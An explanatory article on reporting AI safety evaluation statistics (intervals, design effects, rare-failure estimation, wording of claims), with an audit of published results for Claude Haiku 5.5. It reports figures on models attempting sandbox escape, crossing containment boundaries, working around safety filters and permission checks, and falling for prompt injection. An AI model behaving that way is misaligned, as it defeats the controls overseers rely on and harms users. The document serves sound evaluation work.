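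Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra prompts, and advises labs to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks but doesn't report how many tasks led to severe flags for both models. If no task did, the interval for the reduction is 30% to 69%. If every task that led to a flag for Astra also led to one for Sol, it is 40% to 64%. With the missing count, readers could work out where the interval falls between these extremes.

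### Many answers to a few prompts

Labs often sample many answers to each prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model from only 90 prompts. That sample is large enough to measure how a model responds to those prompts, but it is much less useful for predicting how the model will respond to new ones, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

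Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. If each prompt has *k* answers, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, then:

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With 100 answers per prompt, the 9,000 answers are as informative as about 830 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about 180 if it is 0.5.

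The correlation can be high in safety tests because failures cluster on a few prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers for every combination of prompt and model. The average failure rate was 14.4%, but 81.7% of the combinations had no failures. If each model's failures had been spread evenly over the prompts, only about 65% would have had none. Several prompts produced failures all three times.

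The same problem arises when prompts are variations on one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems. The score typically varied between random selections by 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% intervals were about as wide in both cases, so in the second case they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

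Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of results within a group. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But they are unreliable when there are few groups. With ten templates, Qiu found that resampling whole templates gave intervals that were too narrow and contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu did better by estimating the correlation from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On tests that reused templates, these intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time when the score was a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt.

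We can widen the interval for a failure-rate ratio in the same way. If the design effect is 4, the standard error doubles, and the interval for 20 failures against 10 becomes 0.11 to 2.26. For a paired test, a simpler method is to average each model's results on each prompt and treat the difference between the two averages as a single observation.

Sampling each prompt more than once still has some value. In an example where prompts vary widely in difficulty, Miller calculates that a second answer to each prompt reduces the variance of the score by a third, and that no number of answers could reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few answers per prompt, a lab usually gains more by writing new prompts.

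### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary test to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The second figure shows how much a single answer can miss, though it isn't a failure rate per answer. The result also supports Miller's advice not to turn down a model's randomness to get steadier scores.

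Sampling enough answers becomes impractical when failures are rare. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a lab might need about a million samples for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. These would contain only about ten failures, so the estimated rate could be off by almost a factor of two in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a second model fails half as often, a lab would need about 4.7 million samples from each model.

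Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/50 of a failure. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In some cases, 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

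Without changing the model, Liu and colleagues pause a large set of answers partway through, copy those that seem to be heading toward a failure, and drop some of the others. Each partial answer has a weight, which is divided among its copies so that they don't inflate the estimate. The estimate is correct on average even if the guesses about which answers will fail are poor, though poor guesses make it less precise. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from particle simulation.

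Liu and colleagues and Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, not how often it will fail in use. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Both methods also depend on a grader, and at such low failure rates its false alarms could easily outnumber real failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between prompts. They estimate the probability of failure for each prompt in a test, then use the pattern among the highest probabilities to forecast the worst cases in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test set.

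### Choosing the best result

These intervals all assume that the lab chose its comparison before seeing the results. If it runs many tests and puts the largest improvement in the headline, that figure will usually be exaggerated, because chance probably helped the new model on that test.

Suppose an old model is expected to fail on 20 of 1,000 prompts in each of several independent tests. The next table shows the approximate reduction a lab would find in its best test.

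| Number of tests | Best result if nothing improved | Best result if every failure rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% fewer |
| 5 | 31% fewer | 68% fewer |
| 10 | 38% fewer | 72% fewer |
| 20 | 44% fewer | 76% fewer |

A lab with ten tests could therefore announce 38% fewer failures for a model that is no safer. Real tests often overlap, which reduces the exaggeration, but labs also choose among definitions of failure, reasoning settings and older models to compare against. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, for example, the ratio between models' failure rates depended on whether the failures included gibberish and answers to prompts the model should have refused.

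Announcing only statistically significant results can exaggerate the improvement. If the old model failed on 20 of 1,000 prompts, the new one must fail on nine or fewer for the result to be significant in an unpaired test. Any reduction announced would then be at least 55%, even if the true reduction is 40%.

When the new model rarely fails, the choice of setting can greatly change the multiple. In an updated version of OpenAI's test of whether a model admits that its search tool is missing, Sol failed 77.8% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and Astra failed 1.6% of the time, so Sol's rate was 49 times as high. Astra failed 3.3% of the time when OpenAI gave it a simulated 30-minute deadline, which lowered the multiple to 24. The absolute difference fell only from 76.2 to 74.5 percentage points.

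*PresenceBench* (2026) shows how to report an uncertain result. In one comparison, models that followed a policy for adapting to the user's state had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 for the unmodified models. The researchers reported the counts and an interval for the absolute difference, −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, rather than a sixfold increase in failures. The *p*-value was 0.116, rising to 0.579 after adjustment for the number of safety comparisons. They called the result "hypothesis-generating" and did not claim that the policy was less safe.

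Such an adjustment guards against false discoveries, but it doesn't correct the size of the reported reduction. To correct that, a lab can rerun the test it chose for the headline with new prompts and publish the second result. Because the new prompts had no part in the choice, luck is as likely to hurt the new model's result as to help it.

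## Writing a claim and checking someone else's

A lab can guard against picking its most flattering result by drafting the public sentence before it runs the test, with blanks for the numbers. The work then goes in this order:

1. Name the bad outcome, the unit that is counted (attacks, responses or tasks) and the number of attempts per case.
2. Run both models on the same cases with the same settings. Include cases that nobody selected because an earlier model had failed on them.
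3. Have people review the responses that the grader flagged for either model, along with a sample of those it passed.
4. Write down each model's failures and cases, then compute the failure-rate ratio with its interval, and the success-rate ratio.
5. Choose what to report according to what readers will use it for.
6. Fill in the blanks and publish the sentence, even if the result is disappointing.

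### Which measure suits which purpose

The fifth step has no single answer, and each choice in this table has a serious objection.

| Purpose | What to report | Strongest reason to choose otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the public about rare failures | Both failure rates, then the relative reduction | With only a few failures, the percentage is mostly chance |
| Deciding whether to deploy a model | Failures per 1,000 or per million real uses | The only measured rates may come from adversarial tests, which can't be converted into real-world rates |
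| Comparing gains from different baselines | Failure-rate ratio and success-rate ratio side by side, with a warning if they disagree | The decision may depend on how many failures each gain avoids, which neither ratio shows |
| Fitting a statistical model across tasks | Log-odds, converted back into failure rates | If a fix removes the same share of failures on every task, the logarithm of the failure rate fits better |
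| Describing performance near the middle of the scale | Both rates and the difference in percentage points | Customers with a much lower baseline can't apply the difference to their own use |

Anthropic applied the objection in the first row to one of its own results. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, which summarizes its system cards, that an automated attacker made 2,800 attempts to hijack Claude Fable 5.1 while it operated a computer. Two succeeded, compared with five against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic called the two models comparable rather than claiming 60% fewer successful attacks, because the difference "is not distinguishable from noise". That was the right decision, since two equally safe models would split seven successes at least this unevenly 45% of the time. Against the older Claude Fable 5, 70 attempts (2.50%) succeeded, so a claim of 97% fewer successful attacks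 than against that model would have been well supported.

For deployment decisions, the best numbers come from monitoring real use. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks inside the company in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million. That limit is more useful to a company deciding whether to use the model than a failure rate from an adversarial test. But Anthropic's staff may use the model differently from customers, and the figure leaves out whatever the monitoring missed. If a company has only adversarial results, the relative reduction may be a better guide than an invented rate per million.

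The rates should also describe the product people will use. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts when it ran as a browser agent without safeguards, but in 0.5% with them. The first figure is useful for judging the model, and the second for deciding whether to let it browse.

Without safeguards, the older Sonnet 4.6 was hijacked in 50.7% of attempts, so this comparison is near the middle of the scale. Failures were 38% less common with Opus 4.8, and successes were 39% more common. These ratios give nearly the same impression, so the choice between them matters little. It is simpler to state the difference, which is 19.2 percentage points, or 192 fewer hijackings per 1,000 attempts.

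### A sentence to fill in

This template holds everything a reader needs to recompute the claim. The words in italics are the blanks.

> On *test set and conditions*, *new model* produced *bad outcome* in *count* of *count* cases (*rate*), compared with *count* of *count* (*rate*) for *old model*. That is *relative reduction* fewer (failure-rate ratio *ratio*, 95% interval *low* to *high*). *Grader* judged the outcomes.

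Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political even-handedness come close to filling it. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides. Another Claude model checks whether the two answers have similar depth and quality. Through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% and Sonnet 5 scored 86.2%. If those scores are the share of pairs that passed, the counts follow, and the counts give the interval:

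> On Anthropic's 1,350 pairs of political requests, sent through the API without added instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated the two sides unevenly in about 28 pairs (2.1%), compared with about 186 (13.8%) for Claude Sonnet 5, as judged by another Claude model. That is 85% fewer (failure-rate ratio 0.15, 95% interval 0.10 to 0.22).

The interval treats the pairs as independent, although each topic has nine. If all nine pairs on a topic always passed or failed together, the interval would widen to 0.05 to 0.49, which still means at least 51% fewer uneven answers. The grader is a larger worry, because it came from the same family of models and the summary gives no error rates for it.

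The size of the reduction also depends on the conditions. On claude.ai, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions, uneven answers fell from 4.3% to 1.0%, a 77% reduction. On a related measure, Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse through the API, acknowledging opposing views in 41.4% of cases, compared with 45.7% for Sonnet 5. A lab that announced only the 85% figure would be accurate about even-handedness but would give readers too favorable a picture of how the model handles politics.

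A claim from November has more blanks. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports how often Anthropic's Mythos models tried to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox for the test. In the template, his account looks like this:

> In scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape in about 3.1% of cases (*counts not given*), compared with 21% (*counts not given*) for Claude Mythos 5.1. That rate is 85% lower (failure-rate ratio 0.15, *interval not given*, *grader not given*).

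The reduction is again 85%, but readers of the article can't tell how precise it is. The interval would run from 54% to 96% fewer attempts with about 100 scenarios per model, and from 79% to 90% with 1,000. The direction is hardly in doubt, because the two rates are so far apart.

The description of the test set matters more here. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to cross a containment boundary in 1.5% of cases in its sandbox evaluation. If both models faced the same scenarios, the newer Mythos 5.2 tried about twice as often as Opus 5.5. If Mythos 5.2 faced weaker sandboxes, the two figures aren't comparable. Gangwar also writes that the new models are less likely to hallucinate but gives no rates, so every number in the template would be blank for that claim.

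### Wording

Careless wording can make a claim misleading even when its numbers are complete. The first example in the next table uses a Gray Swan test from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The second and third use VentureBeat's browser figures, and the last uses Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 on requests that could reinforce disordered eating.

| Rule | Bad | Good |
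|---|---|---|
| Avoid "times safer" and "X% safer" | Opus 5 is 64% safer than Opus 4.8. | Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. |
| Separate "percent" from "percentage points" | Hijackings fell by 19.2%. | Hijackings fell by 19.2 percentage points, from 50.7% to 31.5% of attempts. |
| Never turn an odds ratio into "less likely" | Attacks are 55% less likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 than against Sonnet 4.6. | Attacks are 38% less likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 than against Sonnet 4.6 (31.5% and 50.7%). |
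| Name the bad outcome | Opus 5.5 had a harmless response rate of 95.64%, slightly below Opus 5's 96.89%. | Opus 5.5 gave potentially harmful responses to 4.36% of the requests, up from 3.11% for Opus 5. |

The bad version in the last row is close to Anthropic's own wording. Potentially harmful responses became 40% more common, even though the two success rates look similar. (On claude.ai, the difference was within the margin of error.) The same problem makes OpenAI's robustness scores hard to compare with Anthropic's figures, as VentureBeat points out, because Anthropic reports the attacker's success rate. Both companies could fix this by reporting how often the bad outcome occurs, though their tests would still be different.

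Adverbs deserve the same suspicion as bare percentages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "much less likely" than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse, but gives no rate in that sentence. The same list of improvements reports that Opus 5.5 cut a web app's load times in 39 of 40 tries in a performance test. A count would have been just as useful for the safety claim.

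A score of zero isn't enough evidence for the word "solved" in The Decoder's headline. In the test behind it, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of such scenarios. "No attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios" is just as short as the headline and doesn't imply anything about untested scenarios.

### An audit of Claude Haiku 5.5

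Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, 2026. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it the company's cheapest, fastest and most capable small model so far. The Transparency Hub describes it as "substantially better" than Haiku 4.5 at resisting malicious users and prompt injection. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report, adds results on harmful and harmless requests.

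These sources supply most of the rates an auditor needs, though often as success rates. When an announcement gives the relative reduction *R* and only one other figure, the old rate can still be recovered:

- from the new failure rate: *p*₀ = *p*₁ / (1 − *R*)
- from the fall in percentage points, *D*: *p*₀ = *D* / *R*

The next table recomputes the measures for every result with a rate for both models.

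| Bad outcome | Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 | Relative reduction | Success-rate ratio | Absolute difference | Odds ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't refuse a harmful coding request | 33.4% to 15.7% | 53% | 1.27 | 17.7 points | 0.37 | −0.99 |
| Didn't help with a permitted security request | 11.3% to 1.1% | 90% | 1.11 | 10.2 points | 0.09 | −2.44 |
| Didn't refuse a harmful computer task | 41.1% to 17.4% | 58% | 1.40 | 23.7 points | 0.30 | −1.20 |
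| Fell for a prompt injection within 15 attempts | 83.2% to 7.1% | 91% | 5.53 | 76.1 points | 0.015 | −4.17 |
| Responded badly in an election conversation, API | 7% to 1% | 86% | 1.06 | 6 points | 0.13 | −2.01 |
| Responded badly in an election conversation, claude.ai | 13% to 2% | 85% | 1.13 | 11 points | 0.14 | −1.99 |
| Refused a harmless request | 3.05% to 0.82% | 73% | 1.02 | 2.2 points | 0.26 | −1.34 |

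Anthropic ran 61 harmful coding requests 10 times each. Haiku 4.5 refused in 66.6% of runs and Haiku 5.5 in 84.3%, so they failed to refuse in 204 and 96 of 610 runs, respectively. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction in failure rate would be 42% to 62%. In the worst case, where all ten runs of a request always end the same way, it would be 7% to 76%, which still excludes zero.

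Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, up from 88.7%, so its gain on harmful requests didn't come from refusing more of everything. This is the most convincing result in the audit, because a model that had only become more cautious would have done worse on the permitted requests. The gain on permitted requests is larger by relative reduction, but the gain on harmful requests is larger by success-rate ratio, so a claim that ranked them would need the warning in the choice table.

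Anthropic also places Haiku 5.5's refusal rate slightly below Sonnet 5.5's (85.2%) and above Opus 5.5's (81.0%). The data don't support that order, because the larger gap, with Opus 5.5, is 3.3 points, and the margin of error is about 4.2 points even if all the runs are independent.

Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of 112 harmful computer tasks, up from 58.9%. No whole number of refusals out of 112 gives 82.6% (92 gives 82.1% and 93 gives 83.0%), so Anthropic presumably ran the tasks more than once. Two runs of each would fit both figures. If we cautiously count each task only once, the interval for the reduction is 33% to 73%, which still shows an improvement here too. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each refused 79.5%, a difference of three or four tasks, which is again too small to show which model refuses more often.

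On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% to 7.1%. A marketer could call Haiku 5.5 "12 times safer" by comparing how often attackers succeeded, "5.5 times safer" by comparing how often they failed, or "65 times safer" by comparing the odds. Pogorelec's headline of "much better" is accurate by all three measures.

The 7.1% is an average, though, and the rate varies widely by type of work. Attackers succeeded in 0.2% of coding scenarios, 4.0% of those with other tools, and 24.4% of those where the model operated a computer through its screen. For these to average 7.1%, screen-based scenarios must make up between 15% and 29% of the test and account for between 52% and 98% of the successful attacks. This confirms Anthropic's statement that most of the remaining vulnerability is in screen-based work. That matters to customers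 because Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for browser use, which may involve similar work. They should plan around the 24.4% until they have a rate for their own setup, including any added safeguards.

**Attackers tuned to Claude.** In a separate test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 54 scenarios. Against Haiku 4.5, it succeeded in 58% of attempts on coding tasks and 19% on computer tasks. Against Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, a reduction of at least 99.8% and 99.5%, respectively. But Gray Swan had trained the attacker against previous Claude models, which may have put Haiku 4.5 at a disadvantage.

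Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5's result here as in line with those of its most advanced models, which is true only of this test. On Gray Swan's other benchmark, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 seven times as often as against Opus 5.5 (7.1% versus 1.0%), and Anthropic acknowledges that Haiku is less robust there.

Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, so its true failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%. It refused one of 300 legitimate election requests (0.33%), while Haiku 4.5 refused none, so the relative increase is undefined. Anthropic rightly treats the difference as within the margin of error.

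The longer conversations are harder to judge because the summary doesn't include how many there were. With rounding alone, the 86% reduction through the API could be anywhere from 77% to 93%. If there were only 100 conversations per model, a fall from seven failures to one could also be due to chance, though the fall from 13 to two on claude.ai probably would not be. An improvement is likely, but "86% fewer" is too precise.

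**General requests.** With a near-final version of the claude.ai instructions, Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests, a failure rate of 29 in 10,000. Pogorelec gives no matching rate for Haiku 4.5, so this figure can't support a claim of improvement. The fall in wrong refusals, about 22 per 1,000 harmless requests, is a real comparison. Its precision depends on the number of requests, which Pogorelec also omits.

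Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in one area, longer conversations about weapons, when Anthropic tested it through the API without instructions. There is no rate for this decline, so readers can't weigh it against the gains, but it rules out a blanket statement that Haiku 5.5 is safer than Haiku 4.5.

Some low rates also reflect limited ability more than caution. A pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of challenges in a test of multi-stage cyberattacks, compared with 67.6% for Opus 5.5. That is 95% lower, but Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards to measure ability. A small model that can't carry out an attack is less dangerous in that respect, though the figure doesn't show that training made it better behaved.

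A defensible headline claim would include both the average and the weak spot: "Within 15 attempts, attackers using hidden instructions succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of Gray Swan's test scenarios, compared with 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. When Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded in 24.4%."

### What reporting standards ask for

Medical journals can point authors to CONSORT, which asks for both relative and absolute effects. Guidance for AI evaluations is newer and less strict. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that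 the draft's practices are voluntary. They cover three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results.

A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends explicit statistical models for benchmark results. As NIST's *New Report* explains, common methods can depend on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance, or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. These problems are a strong argument for publishing intervals and for the fourth row of the choice table. They don't settle how a lab should describe the change between two models, since a lab could calculate a good interval for each score and still advertise "twice as safe".

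In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations. The document does not cover how to interpret results, adversarial testing of safeguards, or evaluations of agents, although NAAIMES notes that many of the practices apply to agents too. Much of the Haiku 5.5 audit and most of the prompt-injection figures that labs publish fall into these excluded areas.

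This guidance is voluntary or advisory, so labs don't have to publish both failure rates, the number of cases and an interval. A stricter standard could require all of them for any relative safety claim. This would add little work, because a lab needs the same counts to calculate the percentage it advertises.
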